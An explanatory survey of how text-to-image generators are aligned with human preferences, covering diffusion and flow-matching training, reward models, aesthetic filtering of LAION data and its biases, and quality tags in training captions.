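# Preference Alignment of Generative Image Models, 2022 to 2026

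## What it means to align an image generator with preferences

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images, mostly from the web, which teaches it to imitate almost anything in the collection. Preference alignment is the set of methods that move the generator from imitating its training images towards producing images people prefer. Some of these methods change the training data, and others change the trained model.

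### How a generator learns and draws

Most current generators descend from a recipe that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, were the first to bring to high image quality. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise from random noise in many small steps, and it learns to do so from images that the developer has spoiled on purpose. Take a training image $x_0$, draw random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, pick a step $t$ at random (Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps), and mix the two:

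$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so $x_t$ runs from a faintly grainy picture to practically pure noise. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and has to predict the noise. Its loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the squared error of that prediction:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

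Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $c$ is the caption, an input that text-to-image models add to the 2020 models. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats.

Most generators since 2024 use a close relative of this scheme, flow matching, which goes back to *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (2022). The network learns a velocity field, which at every point gives the direction and speed of travel, and *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) states the aim as finding a field whose flow carries the noise distribution to the data distribution. In the common version, rectified flow, the path between image and noise is a straight line with $t$ running from 0 to 1:

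$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|(\epsilon - x_0) - v_\theta(x_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

Sampling starts at $t=1$ and follows the predicted velocity back to $t=0$. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) gives 40 steps as the default for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model from Stability AI. The standard sampler adds no noise along the way, so the same prompt and starting noise always produce the same image. Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 are rectified-flow models, though *ConceptAttention* (2025) calls them diffusion models for convenience, and most people also call them that.

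The generator receives its text through networks that others have already trained. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of Stable Diffusion 3. An autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and can restore it) shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of eight, and all noising and denoising happens in this smaller space. Frozen text encoders turn the caption into vectors. The generator processes these vectors and the image patches as one sequence, so information can pass both ways between text and image.

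A model trained this way can still follow its prompt rather loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training the developer drops the caption at random for a share of the images, so one network learns to denoise both with a prompt and without. During sampling the network makes both predictions at every step, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

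$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ is the empty caption, and $w=0$ means no guidance. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) writes the same rule with a guidance scale $s = 1+w$, where 1 means no guidance, so comparing settings from two papers requires knowing which convention each one uses. The rule also applies unchanged to velocities.

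Roughly speaking, guidance shifts samples towards images whose captions are easy to guess. Ho and Salimans found that this improves individual images but reduces variety, and that the loss of variety grows with the guidance weight $w$. So a generator can trade diversity for apparent quality before anyone collects preference votes.

### Why a good fit to web images disappoints

Neither loss depends on what a viewer thinks of the image. Both fall as the network's predictions get closer to the training images, whatever those images are like. Given the prompt "a dog in a park", a model that fitted its data perfectly would produce the full range of pictures that carry such captions on the web, including cluttered snapshots, thumbnails and watermarked stock photographs. Fine portraits would appear only as often as they do in the data. The model would have achieved the lowest possible loss, even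 though the person who typed the prompt wanted a fine portrait.

Ho and colleagues found a related gap in 2020. They trained one model on the exact likelihood bound and another on the simplified loss above, using CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. The exact bound gave a slightly better statistical fit, at 3.70 bits per dimension against 3.75 (lower is better). But its images were much worse, with an FID of 13.51 against 3.17. FID measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better here too. They also found that most of the information their models encoded described details too fine to see. All these details contribute to the training loss, even though a person looking at a portrait may care about little besides the eyes and the hands.

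Web captions make the problem worse because they tend to name the subject and leave out the background, the composition and any writing in the picture. A model trained on them therefore learns little about how to follow those details in a prompt. When Esser and colleagues replaced half of the original captions with machine-written ones, the score on the GenEval benchmark rose from 43% to 50%. GenEval uses an object detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions, and the score for positions rose from 6.5% to 18%.

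The same paper also has evidence on the other side, though I don't think it contradicts the earlier evidence. As Esser and colleagues made their models larger and trained them longer, the loss on held-out images fell and human ratings rose. The two were so closely correlated that they recommend the loss as a general measure of performance.

A larger model imitates all its training images better, including the good photographs, so fit to the data and appeal can rise together with model size. But at any given size, developers still have to decide which of its possible images the model should produce by default. Esser and colleagues themselves filtered out images with low predicted aesthetic scores before training and ran a preference stage at the end.

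What a model draws by default can differ greatly from what it is able to draw. Zhang and Liu (2026) measured this in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* by generating 32 images for each of GenEval's 553 prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. For prompts about single objects, pairs of objects, counting and colours, at least one of the 32 images was right for 347 of 353 prompts. A single image got the count right only 55% of the time, but this rose to 94% after reinforcement learning with the method of Liu and colleagues. On these skills, training mostly made the model do regularly what it could already do occasionally. For spatial relations, however, the base model placed two objects as asked in 16% of images and the trained model in 94%, and picking the best of 128 base images did not close the gap.

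### Looks, faithfulness and defects

A person who picks one image over another may be judging how good it looks, how well it matches the prompt, or whether it has defects such as a sixth finger or a distorted face. Papers use the word "preference" for all of these, often without saying which.

Esser and colleagues partly distinguished these criteria. Their raters compared pairs of images and answered separate questions: which image followed the text more faithfully, which was of higher quality and more pleasing, and which spelled the requested words correctly. Spelling overlaps two criteria, since a garbled shop sign both departs from the prompt and looks broken. No question specifically covered extra fingers, which presumably counted against "quality".

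Faithfulness to the prompt probably decides more votes than the word "preference" suggests. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) shows pairs from strong generators in which both images look good and annotators chose the one that matched the prompt, for example the one with two portals instead of one. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens. *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a study in which six participants judged overall quality, visual appeal and match with the text separately over 50 prompts. Its own model received 72%, 63% and 67% of the choices, respectively. Six people are too few to interpret the differences between these figures, but asking three questions is the right design because one overall vote would have hidden them.

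The three can also conflict. A faithful answer to "blurry phone photo of a messy kitchen" is an ugly picture, and a generator trained to produce pleasing images will tidy the kitchen. Even within faithfulness, gains in one skill can come with losses in another. After its preference stage, the largest Stable Diffusion 3 model rose from 0.68 to 0.71 on GenEval overall and from 0.74 to 0.83 on colours, but fell from 0.40 to 0.34 on placement. In an example from Zhang and Liu, the base model responds to "a purple bear" with a purple toy, which the benchmark's detector classifies as a teddy bear and marks as wrong. One version of the model, trained against that detector without any restraint, drew a bear the detector accepts, but always in the same pale style.

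### From votes to scores

The basic unit of data is the preference pair: two images for one prompt, one of them marked as preferred. A pair gives an order and no amounts. To get numbers, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one image wins:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two images have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring image a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Only differences between scores matter, so a score on its own has no meaning.

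A reward model is a network that gives an image, usually together with its prompt, such a score $r$. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, write out the standard loss for training one on pairs of a preferred image $x_w$ and a rejected image $x_l$ for a prompt $p$:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(p, x_w) - r(p, x_l)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry formula again, so the loss is low when the model gives high probability to the choices people made. PickScore, a widely used reward model, was trained on a large set of such choices, and its single score reflects both visual quality and how well the image matches the prompt.

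Giving each image a single score assumes that taste doesn't differ from person to person, which is a strong assumption. If half of the voters always choose the photograph and the other half always choose the painting, both images get the same score, as if every voter had tossed a coin.

Researchers also use reward models instead of people to create new preference pairs. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) generates eight images per prompt, ranks them with five automatic scorers and averages the ranks. It then uses the same five scorers to test the trained model. A gain on such a test shows that training raised the scores it was meant to raise, but doesn't show whether people like the images better.

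Once there is a score, a developer can train the generator to raise it, and here a restraint becomes necessary. A reward model is only an approximation of human judgment, and a generator under pressure will find images that score well for the wrong reasons. The usual restraint is the KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference model, normally the model before preference training:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0, c)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

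The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's output distribution $\pi_\theta$ has moved from the reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and it is zero when the two agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the flow-matching version of Liu and colleagues, the penalty at each step is the squared difference between the two models' velocities, times a known factor, so it is easy to compute. When they trained on PickScore without the penalty, their measures of image quality held up but the variety of the images collapsed. The penalty also preserves the reference model's mistakes along with its strengths. In Zhang and Liu's example, the purple bear was still a toy when the penalty was used.

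Whole generators get scores too. An Arena score is an Elo-type rating, as in chess, computed from many blind votes in which users see two images from unnamed models and pick one. Elo is Bradley-Terry on another scale:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

For a lead of 100 points, the exponent is $-0.25$, and $10^{-0.25}$ is about 0.56, so the higher-rated model's expected win rate is $1/1.56$, or about 64%. A lead of 20 points, which can separate neighbours on a leaderboard, gives an expected win rate of about 53%. The ratings are valid only within the pool of models and voters that produced them, and a developer can't tell from a high score whether users liked how the images looked or how well they followed the prompt.

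### The order of the work

The full alignment process has six steps. The developer first filters out poor images, then tags the rest by quality so that the model can learn to tell the grades apart. After pretraining, the developer tunes the model on a small set of excellent images. The developer then collects preferences, usually on the model's own output, and optimizes the model on them, either directly or through a reward model. Finally, the developer evaluates the model with people and with metrics not used in training. Few published models go through all six steps, and many teams repeat the last three.

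The field assembled this sequence over about four years:

- **2022:** The non-profit LAION releases LAION-Aesthetics, web images selected by a predicted aesthetic score.
- **2023:** Lee and colleagues apply reward-weighted training on human feedback to Stable Diffusion.
- **2023:** The Pick-a-Pic dataset gathers votes from people who are using an image generator.
- **2023:** Meta presents Emu, tuned on a small hand-picked set of images.
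- **2023:** Diffusion-DPO brings direct preference optimization to diffusion models.
- **March 2024:** Esser and colleagues report a DPO stage in Stable Diffusion 3.
- **May 2025:** Flow-GRPO brings online reinforcement learning to flow-matching models.
- **August to December 2025:** Qwen-Image, Seedream 4.0, HunyuanImage 3.0, Z-Image Turbo and LongCat-Image all report preference training.
- **2026:** Zhang and Liu separate, skill by skill, what reinforcement learning adds from what the base model could already draw.

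The entry for late 2025 is based on a survey of 14 models by Duan and colleagues. They found no explicit report of preference training before May 2025, but found it in every model from August 2025 on that has a public technical report. The change was less sudden than this suggests, because the survey omits Stable Diffusion 3, which was trained on preferences earlier. The survey also doesn't establish whether four commercial models, including Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, were trained on preferences, because their makers haven't disclosed it.

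## Filtering training images by predicted aesthetic score

Developers can first account for people's taste when they choose the training images. Removing dull and broken images from a web collection changes what the generator imitates without requiring a change to the training loss. Nobody can look through billions of images, so developers use an aesthetic predictor, a small model that predicts how people would rate an image's looks. Later work followed the example of a predictor from the non-profit LAION, which had gathered 5.86 billion captioned web images in its LAION-5B dataset.

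### From ratings to a subset

*LAION-AESTHETICS* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes a procedure that starts with people's answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" For the first version of the predictor, they rated generated images from Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC), a collection that a bot on the chat service Discord gathered from volunteers who typed prompts and rated the results. Biderman, in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*, gives its later size as over 238,000 images and 176,000 ratings. LAION fitted version 1 when the collection held only 5,000.

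The predictor works on a summary of each image. CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match pictures with captions, turns the image $x$ into an embedding $e(x)$, a list of 768 numbers. The predictor multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s(x) = w \cdot e(x) + b$$

Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ so that $s(x)$ is close to the ratings. Once the embeddings are computed, scoring billions of images takes little compute. The developer then picks a threshold $\tau$ and keeps every image with $s(x) \ge \tau$.

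A linear aesthetic predictor can measure only how far an image's CLIP embedding lies along a single direction. CLIP learned by matching images with captions, so its embeddings reflect an image's subject at least as much as its quality. If the raters liked mountains, even a mediocre photograph of a mountain gets a higher score.

For version 2, Schuhmann used 176,000 ratings from SAC, LAION volunteers' ratings of 15,000 logos, and Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA), a research collection of 250,000 photographs with votes from the competition site dpchallenge.com. Some larger networks he tried predicted the ratings slightly more accurately, but he kept the linear model because its ranking of LAION's images looked best to him.

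### The data schedule of Stable Diffusion 1

Schuhmann gave the resulting subsets to the team behind Stable Diffusion. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion* model card, by Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, lists the training data for each checkpoint (saved state of the model). The last row of the table comes from a mirror of the withdrawn original, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*.

| Checkpoint | Continues from | Steps | Training images |
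|---|---|---|---|
| v1-1, first part | random weights | 237,000 at 256×256 | all LAION images with English captions |
| v1-1, second part | first part | 194,000 at 512×512 | 170 million images of at least 1024×1024 |
| v1-2 | v1-1 | 515,000 at 512×512 | score above 5.0, at least 512×512, watermark probability below 0.5 |
| v1-3 | v1-2 | 195,000 at 512×512 | same as v1-2 |
| v1-4 | v1-2 | 225,000 at 512×512 | LAION-Aesthetics version 2, score 5 or more |
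| v1-5 | v1-2 | 595,000 at 512×512 | same as v1-4 |

The card lists v1-4 twice, and the other entry gives 195,000 steps on the images used for v1-2. Under either entry, the model trained on the whole English collection at low resolution before it trained on images selected by the aesthetic filter. Including the earlier checkpoints it was built on, v1-5 trained for 1.5 million steps, about 1.1 million of them on filtered images.

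Hardly anyone called this preference alignment in 2022, but the aim was the same. JD-P, in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions Bot*, states that the ratings were for training "Instruct-like aesthetic models" that would help generated images satisfy human preferences. "Instruct" presumably refers to InstructGPT, the language models that OpenAI had tuned on human judgments. LAION's predictor is a reward model in all but name, since it turns human judgments into a score. The filter uses this score to change the distribution $p(x)$ that the generator learns to imitate:

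$$p_\tau(x) = \frac{p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[s(x)\ge\tau]}{P(s\ge\tau)}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for images that reach the threshold and 0 for all others, so each image counts fully or not at all.

Aesthetic filtering differs from the later methods in two ways. Its score ignores the prompt, so it can't reward faithfulness to the prompt. It also scores web images rather than the generator's own output, so training can't teach the generator to exploit the predictor's errors. Some overrated images still pass the filter, and a high threshold tends to concentrate them, because an image can rank highly through either real quality or an inflated score.

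### What a higher threshold does

LAION published the number of images in each one-point score band for version 1. The counts for images with English captions add up to 2.17 billion. Schuhmann gives subset sizes for version 2, out of a total of 2.37 billion.

| Minimum score | Kept, version 1 | Kept, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | – | 1.2 billion (51%) |
| 4.75 | – | 939 million (40%) |
| 5 | 928 million (43%) | 600 million (25%) |
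| 6 | 326 million (15%) | 12 million (0.5%) |
| 6.25 | – | 3 million (0.13%) |
| 6.5 | – | 625,000 (0.03%) |
| 7 | 55 million (2.5%) | – |
| 8 | 3.4 million (0.16%) | – |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 discards 65% of the images that had passed with version 1 of the predictor, and 98% with version 2. A score of 6 therefore means something quite different on each, even though the two predictors share a nominal scale and a designer. A threshold copied from another paper is meaningful only if the predictor is the same, and even then the developer should first check the distribution of scores in the new collection.

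The table also shows that most images that pass the filter score close to the threshold. At a threshold of 5 on version 1, 65% of the kept images score below 6, and only 6% score 7 or more. Small errors in the predictor therefore determine whether many images are kept.

Raising the threshold changes the mix of images as well as the number. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) used version 2 of the predictor to score the open collection of the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. The median score was 5.73 for European paintings and 5.06 for drawings and prints, so more than half of each group passes at a threshold of 5. At 6, 21% of the paintings pass but only 0.7% of the drawings and prints, a ratio of about 30 to 1. At 6.5, the ratio is about 72 to 1. A high threshold can therefore exclude nearly all of one group even when the median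 scores differ only modestly and the filter doesn't consider the type of artwork.

### Whose taste the predictor learned

The museum scores belong to a larger audit of version 2. Taylor and colleagues first compared the roughly 1.2 billion images that LAION had kept, all scoring 4.5 or more, with the subset that scored 6.5 or more. They then scored 249,351 images of artworks from the Met and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia whose images are mostly of work by Western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. Finally, they used the predictor's code, its datasets and an unlisted YouTube video in which Schuhmann explains it to trace how he had built it.

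For the web images, pointwise mutual information measured how often caption words that name groups of people occur among the top-scoring images, compared with how often they would occur there by chance. "Woman" and "women" were the most over-represented of the terms tested, with 15,706 captions in the 6.5+ set. Captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people occurred there less often than chance predicts. The set has only 102 captions with "gay", 20 with "lesbian", 9 with "transgender" and none with "non-binary". Captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were over-represented, and those mentioning Jews or Muslims were under-represented.

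Caption searches are imprecise, because alt text often fails to mention the people in a picture, and the search for "white" presumably also found white dresses and white walls. However, other evidence supports the result for women. The blog post *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes the image-generation company Krea, which found LAION's predictor "highly biased" towards women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright images.

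The sources of the images also change with the score. The 25 most common web domains supply 36% of the 4.5+ set, and many of them are shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts. In the 6.5+ set, the top 25 supply 52%, and the domains new to the list are mostly sites such as DeviantArt and 500px, where independent artists and photographers show their work.

The audit found a strong bias towards realistic pictures in art. Portraits, landscapes and cityscapes make up 39% of WikiArt but 73% of its images that score 6.5 or more. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored that high. Only one of Picasso's 762 images did, and none of Warhol's or Dalí's. Edouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, who painted French street scenes, have 376 of their 384 images in this group. These two painters could account for as many as 70% of the high-scoring cityscapes, so the result for cityscapes should be treated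 with some caution.

Only 177 of the Met's images scored 6.5 or higher, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. No African, Oceanian, Native American, Islamic, Egyptian or ancient West Asian work did. Taylor and colleagues interpret this as an "imperial gaze", the judging of art by white Western taste. The figures are better evidence of a bias towards flat, realistic pictures than of a bias towards the West. Greek and Roman art, the root of the Western canon, has the lowest median score of any department, and only one of 37,709 pieces of European sculpture and decorative art scored 6.5 or higher. Taylor and colleagues also suggest that medium explains part of the gap. Separating the two causes would require comparing paintings with paintings, such as Persian miniatures with Flemish ones.

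The training data may explain both tilts. About 60% of the images used to train version 2 are AVA photographs, which members of an English-language competition site took and judged between 2002 and 2012. For SAC, Taylor and colleagues counted 294 raters, and the 50 most active gave 87% of the ratings. The dataset's documentation warns that the raters were mostly AI developers and enthusiasts, probably in the United States and Europe, with a taste for fantasy and the esoteric. Eighteen volunteers rated the logos. Most images in SAC and the logo set have a single rating, while a typical AVA photograph has about 200.

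Voters on dpchallenge judged each photograph against the theme of a contest, and contests on dark themes such as fear drew lower scores. The AVA paper found that photographs which divided voters tended to be unconventional, and the dataset includes the full spread of votes for that reason. LAION trained on the averages, so an image that half the voters loved and half disliked counts as mediocre.

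None of this proves that different raters would have produced a different ranking, because Taylor and colleagues didn't train a second predictor. They didn't train a generator either, so the audit shows which images pass the filter but not how much the skew carries over to generated images. Their main threshold was 6.5, far stricter than the 5 used for Stable Diffusion. As a rough estimate from their median scores, a threshold of 5 would pass more than half of the Met's European paintings and reject more than half of its Islamic, Egyptian and Asian works. About half of WikiArt's abstract paintings would pass. So the filter used for Stable Diffusion removed much of the Islamic, Egyptian, Asian and abstract art, but not all of it.

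### Current practice

Many developers still use a hard threshold, usually with newer predictors. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) drops images that score below 60 on the predictor ArtiMuse or below 4.0 on DeQA-Score, which measures technical quality. The open dataset *MONET* (2026) discards images from its two largest web sources if their aesthetic score is below 5.0. This rule and one other pre-filter leave about 91 million of 2.8 billion images.

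*Intern Lumina U2* (2026) instead keeps a fixed share of images. A vision-language model, which reads both text and images, grades every picture. After other rules remove images with garbled text or poorly matching captions, the top 70% by aesthetic score stay. Together, the rules keep about 45% of the images from its two sources of curated photographs. Keeping a fixed share prevents unexpected losses like the fall from 600 million to 12 million, but it removes 30% of a collection however good the collection is.

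Developers can also tighten the filter as resolution rises, as Stable Diffusion 1 did in a simple form. At 256×256 the model is learning which words go with which things, and a dull photograph of a tractor is as useful for that as a beautiful one. Fine texture and lighting matter more at high resolution, where the model also needs fewer images. This approach provides some breadth and some polish, though during the later stages the model may still gradually lose styles it learned earlier.

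The mildest form of filtering uses scores only to drop the worst images. *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) drops images with less than an estimated 5% probability of being attractive. It estimates this without collecting ratings, by using a public vision-language model to compare each image with sentences such as "a professional photograph with great composition" and "a low resolution amateur snapshot". The filter therefore reflects the taste of whoever wrote the sentences, though the low threshold limits the harm that odd wording can do.

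Krea used the same restraint for Krea 2, a family of generators it presented in June 2026, and has argued for it most fully. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues object that quality predictors treat blur as a defect even where a photographer wanted motion blur or softness. At the lowest resolution, they rely mainly on filters that take little compute and catch problems such as broken files and extreme textures. As the resolution increases, they add aesthetic and quality scores, with changing thresholds, but only to remove images of extremely poor quality, never to show attractive images more often. According to AI Engineer's (2026) account of a talk by Sangwu Lee, the reason is that oversampling conventionally attractive images shifts the whole distribution, even if each single decision looks sensible.

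In place of one score, Krea filters for five separate problems:

- duplicates and over-represented concepts
- images whose important features captioning models keep missing
- images that cause unwanted biases or artifacts, such as flat-colour backgrounds
- images too intricate to learn at low resolution
- AI-generated images

Lee and colleagues found that even a small share of generated images in the training data biased the model's output, because generated images are easier to learn.

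*Mage-Flow* (2026), by contrast, filters out blurred and nearly monochrome images, which seems to exclude much black-and-white photography.

Lee and colleagues argue for their lenient policy but give no comparison run. The closest experiment is in the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), which compares an early version of the model trained with and without an extra filter. The filter set limits on brightness, aspect ratio and a "natural" score, among other things, so it was broader than an aesthetic threshold. After 1.6 million steps, the filtered model was worse on most measures and its text-rendering score had dropped from 0.52 to 0.12, so the developers abandoned the filter. A likely explanation is that the filter removed posters, signs and screenshots as unnatural, and models learn spelling from these images.

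### What filtering gains and what it removes for good

Filtering has very little downside and makes a generator more likely to produce a decent picture from a short prompt. The developer spends no computing time on thumbnails and scanned receipts, and no later stage has to change. LAION thought little was lost by discarding low-scoring images, judging that those below 5 on version 1 of the predictor were useful for training CLIP but of limited use for generators.

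However, a generator can't learn from an image it never receives. Later stages mostly choose among what a model can already draw, as Zhang and Liu found for counting and colours. If the filter has removed nearly all abstract prints or grainy snapshots, these stages may have nothing to amplify, and the developer has to find such images again and train on them. The excluded styles also become harder to get by prompting. Many companies use the same few predictors, which is one suspected source of the uniform "AI look".

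Flawed images can be kept for training instead of discarded. The *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) credits "defect-aware" training with helping to double ByteDance's dataset. Lee and colleagues argue that even an ugly image is useful if its caption describes it accurately, because the model then learns what to avoid on request. LAION published its scores for the full collection and suggested using them as an input to the model, so that each image is kept and labeled with its score.

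The losses from filtering are easy to miss because tests with ordinary prompts show only the improvement. They appear when users request the kinds of images the predictor scores low, such as a flat poster full of text, a dark and blurred street photograph, or a Cubist still life. Checking for these losses before training takes less work. Developers can score an art collection with known styles and periods, as Taylor and colleagues did, and learn within a day or so which groups a threshold would remove almost entirely. They can also look at a few hundred rejected images from just below the threshold to judge whether those images should have been excluded.

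## Labelling training images with quality tags

Keeping every image and giving the model its score, as LAION suggested, changes training very little. The developer scores each image $x$, as they would for filtering, and passes the score $s$ to the network with the caption $c$. The denoising loss stays the same. The network learns which images go with each combination of caption and score, and users ask for a high score when they generate images.

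### Why asking for a high score works

Bayes' rule shows what the extra input does:

$$p(x \mid c, s) = p(x \mid c)\,\frac{p(s \mid x, c)}{p(s \mid c)}$$

The first factor is the distribution of images that a model trained without labels would generate for the caption. The fraction raises the probability of images that are more likely than average to carry the label $s$, and lowers the probability of the rest. Suppose 8% of the training images captioned "a dog in a park" carry the top label, and that both models fit the data perfectly. The model trained without labels generates top-label images 8% of the time for that caption. The model trained with labels generates only top-label images when given the top label, even though it was not trained to raise a score.

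Labelling gives the model far more to learn from than keeping only the top-grade images, although in theory both would lead to the same distribution. Images of every grade train the same weights, so the model can still learn what a heron looks like from a badly lit photograph, and learn from its label to associate the bad light with a lower grade.

Guidance makes the effect stronger. Instead of the prediction for an empty caption, the sampler can push away from the prediction for a low score. Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2025), in *MIRO*, show that this roughly amounts to sampling from

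$$p_w(x \mid c) \propto p(x \mid c, s^+)\left(\frac{p(s^+ \mid x, c)}{p(s^- \mid x, c)}\right)^{w}$$

where $s^+$ is the requested score, $s^-$ the avoided one and $w$ the guidance weight. Take two images that are equally common at the requested score. The first is ten times as likely to carry the high label as the low one, and the second only twice as likely. With $w=2$, the first becomes $(10/2)^2 = 25$ times as common as the second. The sampler therefore favours images that differ most from low-scored ones, even where the difference has nothing to do with quality.

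### Numbers as inputs

SDXL, Stability AI's 2023 successor to the Stable Diffusion models, used numeric labels to deal with small training images. Discarding images under 256 pixels on either side would have removed 39% of the training data, and enlarging them would have taught the model to produce blurry pictures. Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, kept these images and gave the network each image's original height and width. The network turns the two numbers into a vector and adds it to the vector that encodes the denoising step. When generating a picture, users enter a large size to get a sharp result.

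Podell and colleagues tested the idea by training three models at 512×512 on ImageNet, a research collection of photographs sorted by subject:

| Training images | Size as input | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| only those with both sides at least 512 pixels | no | 43.84 |
| all | no | 39.76 |
| all | yes | 36.53 |

More than half of the improvement came from keeping the small images, and the rest came from the label. But the filter left only 70,000 images, and Podell and colleagues think the model trained on them overfitted. A milder filter would probably have hurt performance less.

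Developers cropped training images at random positions to give them a common shape, and earlier Stable Diffusion models learned from this to draw cats with their heads cut off. SDXL also receives the position of each crop during training. Users can then set the position to (0, 0) to request an uncropped picture, usually with the subject in the centre.

Image size and crop position are facts about a file, so these labels need no rater. The released version of SDXL's refiner, a second model that improves the first model's output, also accepts an aesthetic score, which does reflect taste.

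A score can also measure how well a caption matches its image. *Don't drop your samples! Coherence-aware training benefits Conditional diffusion* (Dufour, Besnier and colleagues, 2024) rates this match with a CLIP model, sorts the ratings into eight bins and gives the network each image's bin. The network learns to ignore captions in low bins while still learning from their images. When the prompt was an armchair in the shape of an avocado, lowering the score made the images lose first the avocado and then the chair.

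Coherence-aware training had the best FID of four ways of handling bad captions. Measured on CLIP features (lower is better), its FID was 69.4, compared with 85.8 after discarding the three worst bins, 91.9 with no treatment, and 98.3 when poorly matched images counted for less in the loss. The filtered model had a slightly better CLIP score for matching the prompt, 26.52 against 26.16, but the 36 people who compared images chose the coherence-aware model for faithfulness 89% of the time. They saw only ten pairs per rival method, so the 89% is a rough measure of a clear preference.

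*MIRO* extends the method to seven scores, which cover looks, human preference and match with the text. Using only an aesthetic score, set to the maximum, lowered a small model's GenEval result from 52% to 33%, while using all seven scores raised it to 57%. Most of the other gains that Dufour and colleagues report are on the scorers that had labelled the training images, so they mainly show that the model follows the scores it is given. *How far can we go with ImageNet for Text-to-Image generation?* (2025), by some of the same researchers, repeats the experiment on ImageNet alone. GenEval rose by 5 points, but CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, helped more.

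### Words in the caption

Developers of anime generators put the label into the caption as ordinary words, which requires no change to the network. Most of them train on Danbooru, an image board whose users have tagged and scored more than 8 million pictures. In *Illustrious*, Park, Koh and colleagues (2024) rank the images by score and add one of six tags to each, from "worst quality" for roughly the bottom 8% to "masterpiece" for the top 8%. Typical scores differ between years and content ratings, so they calculate the percentiles within a moving window. Developers of Animagine XL, another anime model, made a similar correction. In version 3.0 they gave "masterpiece" to any post with more than 150 points, and in version 3.1 they switched to percentiles.

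The captions for Illustrious follow a fixed order: number of people, character, content rating, general tags, artist, quality, year. For two invented drawings of a girl on a beach, and for a user who wants a new one, the texts would look roughly like this:

| Use | Text |
|---|---|
| Training caption, drawing from 2021 in the 95th percentile | 1girl, general, beach, sunset, parasol, (artist's name), masterpiece, recent |
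| Training caption, drawing from 2018 in the 5th percentile | 1girl, general, beach, sunset, (artist's name), worst quality, old |
| User's prompt | 1girl, beach, sunset, masterpiece, best quality |
| User's negative prompt | worst quality, bad quality |

A negative prompt takes the place of the empty caption in guidance, so the sampler steers away from what it describes.

*Tagging*, from the subscription service NovelAI, lists two such scales: quality tags from "best quality" to "worst quality", and aesthetic tags that go down to "very displeasing".

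The creator of Pony Diffusion, a model for cartoon animals and anime, distrusted image-board votes as a measure of quality. *What is score_9 and how to use it in Pony Diffusion* explains that voters also reward explicit content and favourite characters, that older images have had more time to collect votes, and that a score of 100 means different things on different sites. The creator therefore spent weeks grading about 20,000 images from 1 to 5 by hand. A predictor fitted to the CLIP embeddings of these images was used to label the rest, so Pony's quality tags largely reflect one person's taste.

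In version 5, the best images had "score_9" in their captions. For version 6, the creator wanted users to be able to ask for anything above a certain grade, so the best images got a string of six tags, from "score_9, score_8_up" down to "score_4_up". The next grade's string started with "score_8, score_7_up", and so on down. Because the tags in each string always appeared together, the model learned to respond to the whole string, and "score_9" alone has a much weaker effect. The creator noticed this more than halfway through the three-month training run and decided to continue, so Pony's users paste six tags in front of every prompt.

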